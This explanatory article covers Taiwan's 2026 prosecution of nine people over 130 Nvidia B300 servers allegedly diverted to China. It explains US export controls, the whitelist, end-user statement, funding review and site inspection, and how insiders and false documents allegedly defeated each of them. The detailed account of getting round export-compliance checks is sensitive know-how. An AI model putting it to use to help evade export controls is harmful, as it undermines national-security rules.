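# Taiwan's prosecution of nine people over Nvidia B300 servers sent to China

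## The servers, the export rules and the people charged

On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office in Taiwan indicted nine people over the sale of artificial intelligence (AI) servers to China. The prosecutors allege that the company Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips from the US manufacturer Supermicro and falsely stated that they would run in a rented server facility in Taiwan. Seventy-four of the servers reached customers in China. The other 56 were on their way to a company in Japan when Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them, according to the Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2026).

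One of the nine is a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, and two are sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary. The case began to surface in May, when prosecutors asked to detain three people. *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times that month, called it Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. The claims in the indictment remain allegations until a court rules.

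The defendants allegedly got round US export controls. AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) explains that sending these servers to China breaks those controls but is not a criminal offence in Taiwan. The charges over the servers are therefore breach of trust and document forgery.

### The B300 and the server around it

The B300 is a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A GPU is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for drawing images in video games. The same design suits AI because training or running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and that work splits easily into parts that run side by side.

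A data-centre GPU is of little use without memory, power, cooling, ordinary processors to send it work, and fast links to the other GPUs working on the same job. An AI server is a computer that combines the GPUs and these other parts in one housing. Supermicro builds such servers with chips from Nvidia and other designers, so a customer can get B300s from Supermicro without buying directly from Nvidia.

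Nvidia still has some control over the sale. The Central News Agency reporter 王 (2026) writes in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* that buyers of these servers must be on Nvidia's whitelist of customers allowed to order them, and may not resell them. An Nvidia manager could therefore affect a Supermicro order.

Prosecutors counted servers rather than chips in the indictment, so the chip totals here are estimates based on the usual server design. Supermicro sells B300s in systems built on Nvidia's HGX B300, a board that carries eight GPUs. If all 130 servers were of this type, the order came to 1,040 chips, of which 592 reached China and 448 stayed in Taiwan.

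### What the United States restricts

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods go to certain countries or buyers. Since 2022, the United States has banned the export or sale of advanced AI chips to China without a licence, on national security grounds. It does not want to supply computing power that China could use to train advanced models for military or intelligence purposes.

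The controls work mainly through technical limits. A chip that performs above the limit needs a licence, whatever its name, and a chip below the limit may not need one. Nvidia therefore designed weaker chips for Chinese customers after the first round of rules, and in October 2023 the US Commerce Department changed the limits to cover those too. The H20 was Nvidia's next attempt at a chip it could sell to China.

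In April 2025 the United States extended its licence requirement to the H20, then let some sales resume later that year (Associated Press, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more capable than the H20 but from the generation before Blackwell. The offer did not include Blackwell chips.

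The US has relaxed its export rules, but not for the B300. The journalist 何 (2026), in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*, likewise describes a ban on certain chips, followed by permission to export some models with lower performance. The aim is to let China buy American chips but not the strongest ones, which include the B300. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, remarks that illegal exports apparently continue even though Washington has loosened its curbs. This is less odd than it sounds, because permission to buy an older chip does little for a customer who wants the newer one.

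News reports differ on whether the US measure is a ban or a licence requirement. Associated Press writes that the B300 is banned from sale to China, and TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* also describes US controls as prohibiting the sale of the Blackwell chips in the case. The Reuters text in the Taipei Times refers to sales without a licence. Legally, the measure is a licence requirement, but it has the same effect on a buyer as a ban if the government does not intend to grant the licence. The difference hardly matters for the conduct alleged in Keelung, since the prosecutors describe a scheme to hide the Chinese destination from the vendors.

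### How US rules reach a server in Taiwan

US export law can apply to a server sent from Taiwan to Indonesia or Japan because it covers the goods themselves, wherever they are shipped. It can apply in two main ways.

The simpler one concerns goods that come from the United States. These stay under US rules after they leave the country, even if they are sold to a firm in a permitted country. Sending them from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, which can need a US licence just as the first shipment did.

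The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule is important for AI hardware because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. 何 cites the rule in connection with the Keelung case and writes that the servers remained subject to US regulations even though exporting them to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan.

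Which of the two applies to a given server depends partly on where it was built. A separate American case illustrates the first. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other people over servers that allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) and the US Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* both describe the servers as assembled in the United States. Prosecutors treated the shipments as violations of US export law despite the intermediate sale to a third country. Servers assembled in Taiwan would more likely come under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In either case, servers bound for China require a US licence, even if they are transshipped through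 a third country.

US law also affects routine server sales in Taiwan. Nvidia and Supermicro have to obey it, so they ask customers who will use the servers and where, and make the answers a condition of the sale. Taiwanese prosecutors cannot enforce the American licence rule, but a person who gives a vendor false papers, or a vendor's employee who lets a bad order through, may commit an offence under Taiwanese law. The Keelung office built its case on this ground.

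### The defendants and their companies

The nine defendants come from eight companies. Nvidia and Supermicro are the vendors, and Flying Tiger was the buyer. Albatron is a Taiwanese distributor, and Chief Telecom runs the data centre where the servers were supposed to be housed. Both trade on the Taiwanese market, under the codes 5386 and 6561 respectively, according to TechNews' *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026). Chance See handles customs clearance, and Long Wins is a trading firm. Quintai is in the indictment because of a related matter, the alleged siphoning of money from Albatron.

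The prosecutors' statement gives only surnames. The table below follows the list in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Job titles and further details of the allegations come from 王.

| Surname | Company | Position or field | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Nvidia, Taiwan branch | Senior partner manager | Told superiors that the checks on the order were complete and asked them to approve it |
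| Lin | Supermicro, Taiwan subsidiary | Senior sales manager | Handled the order; also a defendant in the Albatron money case |
| Wang | Supermicro, Taiwan subsidiary | Senior sales manager | Hinted to Lin that he knew the servers were going to China, after which Lin agreed to give him a share of the profit |
| Lu | Albatron | General manager | Faces charges over the servers and in the Albatron money case |
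| Tsai | Chief Telecom | Data centre | Worked for the operator of the declared installation site, which lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers |
| Yu | Chance See | Customs clearance | Clearance of the servers for export |
| Wang | Long Wins | Trading | Took part through the trading firm |
| Chen | Flying Tiger | President | Headed the company that bought the servers |
| Ho | Quintai | Person in actual control | Faces charges only in the Albatron money case |

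Prosecutors call Chang, the Nvidia manager, the "key figure" in releasing the B300s, according to Associated Press. They allege that Supermicro's Wang became involved during the second of three deliveries, and that Lin let him share in the proceeds so that he would not expose the plan.

All nine defendants are individuals. AFP and Reuters describe two of them as Supermicro employees. Supermicro calls them former employees and says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to their arrests.

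Two surnames, Wang and Chen, each occur twice in the case. The Wang at Supermicro and the Wang at Long Wins are both defendants. Flying Tiger's president, Chen, is also under indictment, but prosecutors say a second man named Chen actually ran the company. He is a fugitive and is not one of the nine defendants. Taiwanese reports call him the firm's "actual person in charge", a common phrase for someone who controls a company, regardless of who its registered officers are. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) mentions that the authorities have issued a warrant for a company head.

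Prosecutors allege that this Chen resold the 74 servers and gained about US$21.2 million. In his absence, the court will hear the case against the people who allegedly helped to obtain the servers and get them out of Taiwan.

### Why some reports count eight

Several early reports, including those by Focus Taiwan and 王, put the number of people indicted at eight. They describe the same indictment but count only the people covered by the first of its two sets of accusations.

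Eight people face charges of breach of trust and document forgery over the servers. Lin, Lu and Ho face charges over about NT$39 million that they allegedly took out of Albatron. Lin and Lu are in both groups, so nine people are charged in total. 三立新聞網 reports that the charges over Albatron's money fall under the Securities and Exchange Act, which fits with Albatron being a listed company.

Eight of the nine people were charged over illegal exports. The ninth, Ho, is not charged with exporting servers, and his alleged offence concerns a distributor's funds. The AFP and Reuters reports both make this distinction in the text, though they refer to nine people at the top. Nine has since become the usual figure. 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026) still used it in mid-November 2026. Neither the eight nor the nine includes Chen, who is a fugitive.

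## How the order for 130 servers was approved

To order 130 B300 servers from Supermicro, a company in Taiwan had to be on the whitelist and sign an end-user statement declaring who would use the servers, where and for what. Supermicro reviewed the source of the buyer's money. Staff from both Supermicro and Nvidia inspected the site, and Nvidia then decided whether to release the order. Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger passed these checks between February and September 2025 by using false information and with help from employees of the companies that ran them.

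The alleged scheme relied on documents that gave one destination while the servers went to another. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* notes that the case involves no hacking, counterfeit hardware or diverted manufacturing. The false documents still had to get past people whose job was to check them.

### A company in Japan and a place on the whitelist

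Flying Tiger allegedly prepared the resale before it could buy any servers. The most detailed account comes from 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*. The firm's president, Chen, and the fugitive Chen who allegedly ran it thought that reselling high-end AI servers would be hugely profitable. In February 2025 they agreed on a plan with people whom the reports do not identify, and took control of a company in Japan through which the servers would pass on their way to China. 王 calls the Japanese company, roughly translated, a transfer point where the trail breaks. Many goods that cannot be exported to China can be exported to Japan, and a Japanese buyer under the sellers' control would not ask what happened to the servers next.

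Flying Tiger then got onto the whitelist. The whitelist check comes before any particular order, so a vendor can use it to exclude firms that have no plausible use for such machines or that look like fronts for someone else.

Reports differ on whose list it was. 王 describes it as Nvidia's, while 葉 refers to Supermicro's whitelist for buyers of high-end servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing a Digitimes report on the indictment, reports that Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sells B300 systems only to whitelisted buyers. These accounts are compatible if Nvidia decides who may have its restricted chips and Supermicro applies that decision to its customers, but none of the three states this.

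How Flying Tiger got onto the list is unclear. Focus Taiwan reports only that it used undisclosed means. A sub-heading in 葉's article mentions insiders leaking the whitelist, but according to the text below it, the insiders were first approached in July, when Flying Tiger was already on the list. 何 writes that the suspects set up shell companies and fake websites. These could make a trading firm look like a real operator of AI servers, but 何 does not connect them to the whitelist, and neither 葉 nor 王 mentions them.

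If someone inside a vendor helped Flying Tiger pass the whitelist check, that help began months before the events for which prosecutors have named insiders. If nobody did, the check was weak, because a firm already planning to resell servers to China passed it on its own.

The order of events also matters to the charges. A company that buys servers for its own use and later decides to sell them has broken a promise, but its original declaration may have been true. Prosecutors say the Japanese company came first, followed by the whitelist and then the purchase. If the court accepts that sequence, Flying Tiger never meant to keep the servers, and its declaration was false when Chen made it.

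### The approach to insiders

After Flying Tiger was on the whitelist, it learned that buyers in China wanted high-end AI servers. 葉 writes that from July 2025 the company's people approached Lin at Supermicro, Lu at Albatron and Tsai, a project manager at Chief Telecom. Each could help with a different part of the vendors' review.

Lin allegedly explained how Supermicro reviewed sales of high-end AI servers, so that Flying Tiger could prepare the documents in advance, and helped the firm contact Chang at Nvidia to apply for a quota of servers. Flying Tiger needed the quota because being on the whitelist made it an acceptable customer but did not entitle it to any particular number of servers.

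Lu arranged for Albatron to buy the servers from Supermicro on Flying Tiger's behalf. Tsai's task was to make it look as though Flying Tiger had a data centre to run them in.

According to 何, prosecutors say the indicted employees fully understood the strict internal controls that Nvidia and Supermicro applied to exports to China. That knowledge makes it harder for a defendant to argue that he saw the papers as a formality and did not know what they were for, but it is normal in these jobs and proves nothing by itself. Digitimes, quoted by Tom's Hardware, described the compliance regime as "defeated from the inside".

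### The end-user statement

On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president, Chen, filled in Supermicro's end-user statement. He named Flying Tiger as the final user and Taiwan as the place of installation, and described space the company was renting from Chief Telecom. He declared that Flying Tiger would not export or transfer the equipment to parties under US sanctions, and promised to comply with US export controls.

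The two undertakings restrict different sales. US sanctions apply to named companies and people, whereas the licence requirement for a chip like the B300 applies to China as a destination, whoever the customer is. So a buyer could sell to a Chinese company that is on no sanctions list and still break the promise to comply with export controls. Tom's Hardware conflates sanctions with export controls when it gives customers in China as an example of sanctioned parties.

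Supermicro could not tell from the statement alone whether any of it was true, because a buyer who intends to resell will sign the same form as any other buyer. The form is still useful, since it commits the buyer to facts that someone can check, such as an address and a landlord. If the buyer lied, prosecutors can also use the signed form to support a charge of document forgery.

Lin and Lu allegedly submitted the false statement after the site inspection. The timing matters to the case against them because both had been at the site by then, and prosecutors say they knew the declared installation could not work there.

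### The review of the buyer's funds

Supermicro also reviewed where a buyer's money came from. Servers of this class cost several hundred thousand US dollars each, so an order for 130 costs tens of millions. A buyer that has the money itself or borrows it from a bank could plausibly operate a large computing cluster, but a small trading firm that gets the money from someone else may be buying the servers for that person.

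Flying Tiger would have had trouble with this review. Prosecutors say it did not have enough money for the order and that the payment came from a Chinese company, 王 reports. An honest explanation of how it could afford the servers would have revealed the Chinese company's role.

Albatron allegedly solved the problem by placing the order and advancing the payment, so Supermicro was paid by a Taiwanese distributor it already dealt with. According to both 葉 and Tom's Hardware, this kept Supermicro from examining Flying Tiger's finances. The form of the deal was ordinary, since distributors routinely buy from a manufacturer and resell to the final customer, often on credit. The end-user statement still named Flying Tiger, so Supermicro knew who was meant to receive the servers.

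A seller may review a buyer's funds to make sure it will be paid, or to check where the money came from, which matters for export controls even after the seller has been paid. Albatron, a listed distributor, paid in advance, which settled only the first concern. If Supermicro's staff saw the review mainly as protection against a bad debt, they had little reason to look past Albatron. The published accounts do not include Supermicro's internal rules, so it is hard to tell whether the purchase through Albatron exploited a gap in the rules or whether someone ignored them.

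### The inspection at Chief Telecom

An order for 130 servers required a site inspection. 葉, 王 and Tom's Hardware put the threshold at eight or more servers, while Focus Taiwan and 何 write "more than eight". The difference probably comes from the Chinese phrase *yishang*, which people often translate as "more than" but which includes the number itself in Taiwanese legal usage. To stay below the threshold, Flying Tiger would have had to split its purchase into at least 19 orders of seven servers or fewer, which would also have attracted attention.

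The inspection was the only check that vendor staff made on site. Their task was to confirm that the location given in the end-user statement existed, that the buyer had a right to use it and that the servers could run there. Supermicro and Nvidia both sent staff, so in principle neither company had to rely on the other.

The visit took place on 10 September 2025, two days after Chen filled in the statement. Chang of Nvidia and Lin of Supermicro attended, as did Lu for Albatron, Chen for Flying Tiger, and Wang, who controls the trading firm Long Wins. Other Supermicro and Nvidia employees were there, and 葉 describes them as unaware of the scheme.

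Flying Tiger allegedly presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease. A quotation shows only that a customer has asked what some space would cost. A lease would have required Chief Telecom to reserve the space and Flying Tiger to pay for it, and it would normally state how much space and electricity the tenant was getting.

Reports are not entirely consistent about whether Flying Tiger rented any space. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* refers to a fictitious lease and a faked data-centre operation. 葉 also writes that Flying Tiger used the quotation in place of a lease, but then describes the room it rented as far too small. Most likely, Flying Tiger had some space at Chief Telecom and used the quotation to suggest that it had much more. That would have been easier to pass off than an invented site, because visitors would have seen a real room in a data centre.

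Prosecutors say the room plainly lacked the rack space, power and network bandwidth for 130 B300 servers, and that the people in the scheme kept quiet about it.

### Power, space and bandwidth for 130 servers

These three shortages are good evidence because a buyer cannot explain them away. An honest company may have an unusual business model or an unfamiliar owner, but it cannot run servers without enough electricity.

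The servers' power draw and height give a rough estimate of how large the site had to be. Nvidia's published specification for the DGX B300, its own eight-GPU server, lists a power draw of about 14 kilowatts, roughly that of seven electric kettles running continuously. Supermicro's air-cooled B300 server takes up eight of the 42 units of height in a common rack, the metal frame that holds servers in a data centre. The reports do not specify which model Flying Tiger ordered, so the figures below assume the Supermicro server, with the power draw of the DGX B300.

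| Requirement | One server | 130 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the servers | About 14 kW | About 1,820 kW |
| Electricity including cooling, at 30 to 50 per cent extra | About 18 to 21 kW | About 2,400 to 2,700 kW |
| Height in racks | 8 units | 1,040 units, or 26 racks with five servers in each |
| Fast network ports for the GPUs | 8 | 1,040 |

The servers alone would draw about 1.8 megawatts, or about 16 million kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the data centre needs more power to remove it. To supply such a load, an operator has to set aside capacity in its transformers, backup generators and cooling plant, and it would want a firm contract before doing so.

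Rack space, which looks like the easiest of the three requirements to meet, depends on the power supply. At five servers per rack, the 130 servers would fill 26 racks, which would fit in a fairly modest room, but each rack would draw 70 kilowatts. Many racks in ordinary rented data centres have a supply of only 5 to 10 kilowatts, less than the 14 kilowatts needed for one B300 server. Even if the operator could pool the supply of 26 such racks at 10 kilowatts each, the total of 260 kilowatts would run only 18 of the 130 servers.

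The servers need bandwidth both within the site and to the outside world. GPUs that work together on one model exchange data constantly, and in Nvidia's design each has its own port running at 800 gigabits per second. The tenant needs switches and cabling to connect more than a thousand of these ports. The site also needs a fast outside line to bring in training data. Moving one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second and less than one day at 100. The reports mention insufficient bandwidth without distinguishing the internal network from the outside line, which a data-centre operator would normally supply.

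The estimate could be off by a fair margin, since liquid-cooled servers take up less height and a machine draws less power when it is not working at full load. But an installation of 130 of these servers would not be small under any reasonable assumptions. Neither 葉 nor 王 gives the capacity of the room Flying Tiger rented, so nobody outside the case can work out how large the shortfall was.

The power figures may also have been part of the deception. 三立新聞網's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* lists overstated electricity demand among the ways the defendants allegedly avoided scrutiny. A buyer with an inadequate room would seem to gain more by understating its needs, but Flying Tiger may have asked Chief Telecom to quote for a load it never intended to use. The quotation would then have shown a supply large enough for 130 servers, whatever the room could deliver.

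### Nvidia's release of the order

After the inspection, the order still needed Nvidia's approval, which gave senior people there a chance to stop a doubtful sale. They had to rely on colleagues in Taiwan for the facts.

Chang provided those facts. He allegedly emailed senior people at Nvidia to say that the verification was complete and to ask them to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to sell Flying Tiger all 130 servers.

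Prosecutors also accuse Chang of deliberately concealing Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the Chinese source of the payment. Either fact could have led his superiors to ask again who was really buying the servers. Prosecutors therefore treat him as the central figure in the servers' release, although the plan began at Flying Tiger months before his alleged involvement. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) describes the prosecution as the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

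The case against him depends heavily on what he knew. The email was partly true, because an inspection had taken place and Chang had been there. But it was misleading if he knew the room could not hold the servers and let his superiors assume it could.

Chang's presence at the Chief Telecom inspection does not prove that he knew what was going on, since prosecutors accept that other employees of both vendors attended without knowing. If they could miss the shortage of power, Chang could in principle have missed it too. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that distinguishes him from them, such as messages, technical documents he had read or testimony from Lin.

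The allegation about money may be more damaging. A manager could misjudge a data centre's electrical supply, particularly if he works with business partners rather than buildings. He would be much less likely to miss that a customer cannot afford its order and that a Chinese company is paying. If prosecutors can prove that Chang knew this when he asked for approval, his silence will be difficult to explain as a technical mistake. 王's report does not include the evidence for this allegation.

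### What the checks could have caught

If the order happened as prosecutors describe, the vendors had enough checks available to stop it. Someone comparing the server's power rating with Chief Telecom's contract could have found the power shortage in a few minutes. A call to a Chief Telecom manager other than Tsai could have shown that the supposed lease was a quotation. Supermicro could also have asked Albatron for proof of how Flying Tiger would repay it.

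All of these steps depended on someone willing to look for problems. Sales staff are a poor choice, even when honest, because they lose a sale if a check fails. Lin allegedly knew about the resale and profited from it. He told Flying Tiger what the review would involve and then attended the inspection for Supermicro. Because Chang reported the result to Nvidia, the two companies' separate checks no longer gave much independent protection.

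Adding more people to the visit would not necessarily have helped. The reports mention unaware employees, and the inspection still went through. These employees may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge the room, or assumed somebody else had read the contract. An engineer with no stake in the sale, who got the power figures directly from the data centre, would have been a stronger safeguard than several more visitors who trusted the same papers.

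Even a strict inspection before the sale would not have stopped a better-funded scheme. Flying Tiger could have rented a room with two or three megawatts of power, signed a real lease, passed every test of the site and still moved the servers out a month later. The expense would have cut into its profit, so a strict check does have some deterrent effect. But an inspection in September could show only that the servers could run in Taiwan, not that they would stay there.

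To detect the diversion, the vendors would have needed to return after delivery, and the reports do not describe such a visit. A Mirror Weekly article, published by 三立新聞網 as *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／輝達美超微台灣高層涉盜賣 中國3藏鏡人身分曝光*, describes hosting in Taiwan as a pretext and alleges that the people behind the scheme replaced the high-end computers with lower-grade ones. If that is correct, inspectors could have seen running servers and still missed the diversion unless they checked serial numbers or logged in to see which chips were inside.

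## The three deliveries and the money

Supermicro supplied the 130 servers in three deliveries of two, 64 and 64. Prosecutors say the first two deliveries and eight servers from the third reached China. The other 56 never left Taiwan.

Associated Press gives the routes only as totals. Fifty servers went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then the mainland. Focus Taiwan gives the size of each delivery, and the two sets of figures fit together like this:

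| Delivery | Servers | What happened to them | Reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 + 64 = 66 | 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went directly | 66 |
| Third | 64 | 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong; customs stopped 56 | 8 |
| Total | 130 | | 74 |

These totals don't show which route the first two servers took. If both went directly, 14 servers from the second delivery did too. If both went through Indonesia, all 16 servers sent directly came from the second delivery.

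### Two servers for a customer who could not pay

Flying Tiger's first customer wanted only two servers. The fullest account of this sale comes from the Taiwanese magazine Mirror Weekly, in an article carried by the news site ETtoday. Much of the account does not appear in reports of the prosecutors' statement, so it is weaker evidence than those reports. Mirror Weekly also dates both the takeover of the Japanese company and the inspection at Chief Telecom to 2024, a year earlier than the prosecutors do.

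According to the magazine, Lin used this small order to ask for a much larger quota. He emailed Chang at Nvidia that Albatron was applying on a customer's behalf for 64 servers with B300 chips and 64 with B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip, and that the customer needed two of them at once. That total of 128 is close to the number later delivered, but prosecutors count 130 servers, all with B300s. The request may have changed after the email.

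Flying Tiger planned to rent a small separate area on the second floor of the data centre. The area was suitable for two servers and could hold at most 12, less than a tenth of the number eventually ordered.

Mirror Weekly puts the company's registered capital at only NT$8 million, or about US$250,000, which would probably not have bought a single server. An accountant at Albatron became suspicious, and Lu then had the two companies sign a cooperation agreement under which Albatron advanced the purchase money. If this is right, the distributor's accountant noticed a problem that Supermicro's review of funds should have caught, and the general manager found a way around it.

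Then the customer ran short of money and dropped out. Flying Tiger feared that it would lose its place on the whitelist if the purchase failed, so Lu allegedly introduced a Chinese company that had bought from Albatron before. Focus Taiwan also reports that Lu found a Chinese buyer after the first customer could not pay.

This allegation is more serious for Lu than the advance payment, which a distributor might make for any customer, because it suggests that he knew the real buyer was Chinese while the end-user statement named Flying Tiger. He could still argue that he expected the servers to stay in Taiwan, where a Chinese company can own or rent machines in a data centre and use them over the internet. The magazine describes such hosting as the pretext for the orders.

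### Sixty-four servers and an altered power figure

The second delivery, of 64 servers, was 32 times the size of the first, too large to pass off a small corner of a data centre as where it was going. SETN's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／真機房一招騙稽查 排線燈號會亮連專家也中招* (2026), another part of the Mirror Weekly series, reports that Flying Tiger allegedly got around this in March 2026 by having the servers taken to Chief Telecom for temporary storage and presenting the site as their final destination. Tsai allegedly supplied Albatron with a quotation, which again served in place of a contract.

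The quotation originally estimated the power demand at 100 kilowatts. Lin allegedly changed this to 1.3 megawatts, 13 times as much, before passing the document to Chang.

The new figure matched what 64 servers would need. At about 14 kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 900 kilowatts, and cooling at 45 per cent extra brings the total to 1.3 megawatts. On the same basis, the original 100 kilowatts would have run about five servers. The group had too little power but overstated its needs because the quotation had to look as if it came from a customer who really planned to switch on 64 machines.

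It is also easier to prove that a number was altered than to prove what someone understood while walking through a server room, because investigators can compare Lin's version with the one Chief Telecom issued.

The alteration is harder to interpret in the case against Chang. If Lin changed the figure so that Chang would accept the document, the group appears to have been deceiving Chang. If the two men were working together, the false figure would have been meant for Chang's superiors or an auditor, who might check the file later. SETN reports that Chang received the altered document, which is consistent with both explanations.

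The magazine also says that Nvidia and Supermicro staff came to check the servers at Chief Telecom and were misled. Its headline adds that connected cables and lit indicator lights fooled even specialists. Reports of the prosecutors' statement mention only the September 2025 inspection, before any servers arrived. If there was a later visit, the inspectors may well have seen real B300 servers running and been misled about how long the servers would stay.

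The March date also narrows when the exports took place. Prosecutors first asked a court to detain suspects in May 2026, so the 64 servers of the second delivery and the first eight of the third probably left Taiwan within a few months, and possibly a few weeks.

### Eight servers through Japan

Flying Tiger's preparations in Japan in early 2025 contributed little to the successful exports. Only eight of the 74 servers passed through the company there, while 50 went through Indonesia. The Associated Press does not name a recipient in Indonesia or explain why the sellers changed routes for the third delivery.

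The other 56 servers were also supposed to go through Japan, according to *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年* (葉, 2026). The Japanese company would then have handled the whole third delivery, but customs officers ended the plan by asking for an export permit.

葉 also reports that some of those involved allegedly produced false website material and false export applications to hide where the servers were going. The website material would have supported the applications, because an official who doubts a buyer named on a form may look it up online. Mirror Weekly connects the website to the Japanese company, which it says Flying Tiger renamed ECTV and gave a polished web page. If so, the site would have supported the resale rather than Flying Tiger's application to the whitelist, although it could have served both purposes.

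The 16 direct shipments did not go through a foreign intermediary, so any false statement about their destination had to be in the Taiwanese paperwork. That may be why the indictment includes Yu, a customs clearance worker, but the published accounts do not link him to particular shipments.

### The buyers in China

Focus Taiwan reports that Wang, who controls the trading firm Long Wins, brought in another Chinese buyer besides Lu's contact. Wang had also attended the inspection at Chief Telecom. If he did find a customer in China, it is hard to believe he attended with no stake in where the servers went.

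The Associated Press and 王 reports on the indictment do not name any Chinese customer. Mirror Weekly, citing prosecutors, names two companies, Leading and Shanghai Yuanxi (上海元浠). It says two people dealt with Taiwan for Leading and one for Shanghai Yuanxi, and that the Keelung office has issued warrants for all three.

Two companies would be consistent with two introductions, but the matching number is weak evidence that they are the same buyers. "Leading" is also too common a word to identify a company without its registered Chinese name.

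The magazine also claims in another article that the system under China's State Council, the national cabinet, enticed the managers in Taiwan. This is unconfirmed, but if true, the deal would be closer to state procurement than to a commercial resale. In September, 三立新聞網 reported that investigators were still trying to establish whether Chinese officials were involved at all. The charges do not depend on their involvement.

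How the servers are being used in China is not publicly known. The headline of the State Council article describes the people behind the purchase as active in robotics and AI. They may have bought the machines to use themselves, to rent out computing time, or to resell. The roughly 592 chips would be enough to train or run sizeable models if they are all in one place, but whether they are has not been reported.

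### What the US$21.2 million represents

Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds from the 74 servers at US$21,205,531, or about NT$675 million. That is about US$286,600 per server, or US$35,800 for each of a server's eight chips.

In English, "proceeds" can mean either everything a seller receives or what is left after costs. The Chinese reports are clearer, since both 王 and 葉 use *bufa huoli*, unlawful gain, and *huoli* normally means profit. But neither gives the price Flying Tiger paid, the price it charged or how prosecutors calculated the figure.

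The arithmetic also suggests that the US$286,600 was profit. If it were the full sale price, the Chinese customers would have paid US$35,800 per GPU and received the processors, memory, networking and housing for free. The sellers would have no reason to charge so little for a scarce and restricted product.

The price Flying Tiger paid for these servers is unconfirmed, so the markup can only be illustrated. If it paid US$450,000 for each server and gained US$286,600, it resold each one for about US$736,600, which is 64 per cent more than a legitimate customer in Taiwan would have paid. The markup would be 82 per cent at a purchase price of US$350,000 and 52 per cent at US$550,000.

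It is likely that Albatron paid Supermicro in advance, that a Chinese company supplied the money for the purchase, and that Flying Tiger kept the difference between the two prices. It is unclear whether the US$21.2 million is what remained after shipping, customs clearance and payments to people who helped. If it isn't, the organisers ended up with less.

Reports also differ on who made the gain. 王 attributes it to the fugitive Chen alone, while 葉 attributes it to him and Flying Tiger's indicted president, also named Chen. The difference may matter because, of the two, only the president is before the court. Investigators have seized a little over US$457,000 and NT$39.3 million in the case as a whole, which totals about US$1.7 million, or 8 per cent of the alleged gain on the servers.

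The calculation covers only the 74 servers that reached China. At the same gain per server, the 56 that customs stopped would have brought in another US$16 million. Those 56 are still in Taiwan, and somebody has tens of millions of dollars tied up in them. If they cost more than about US$379,000 each, the money spent on them exceeds the entire gain from the 74. Albatron may have borne this cost through its advance payments, or the Chinese customer may have paid for servers it never received.

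### Bonuses and the share for Supermicro's Wang

The insiders allegedly made money in several ways, and some of the payments would have looked normal. Another Mirror Weekly piece, *盜賣晶片獲利6億！ 極樂「AV女優」慶功宴曝光* (葉, 2026), reports that Supermicro paid Lin a sales bonus of US$60,000 and that Albatron at one point approved a bonus of NT$6 million, about US$190,000, for Lu. Flying Tiger also paid for a trip to Yokohama for people who had helped with the order.

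Lin's bonus from Supermicro shows that Lin gained from the order even before any share of the resale. It does not prove that Lin knew where the servers were going, since Supermicro would presumably have paid the same amount if they had stayed in Taiwan.

Lin allegedly gave his colleague Wang a share of the profit to keep him quiet after Wang hinted, during the second delivery, that he knew about the sales to China. 王 does not give the amount or say whether Wang asked for the money or Lin offered it.

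If the court accepts this account, the profit share is evidence against both men. Lin would have had little reason to pay for silence about a sale he believed was legitimate. Wang joined after Nvidia had released the order, so his alleged part was mainly to keep quiet. His silence could still have had a large effect, because the third delivery had not begun and a report to Supermicro's compliance staff might have stopped it.

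His hint also suggests that someone at Supermicro could work out the real destination without being part of the original plan. How he did so is unclear, but he may have seen shipping information, heard from a customer or known Lin well.

### Four invoices to Albatron

Prosecutors allege that the ninth defendant, Ho, joined Lin and Lu in using the server deals as an opportunity to take money from Albatron. The three allegedly had a company, presumably Quintai, which Ho controls, issue four false invoices for services that nobody had provided. Albatron paid NT$39,158,514, about US$1.2 million.

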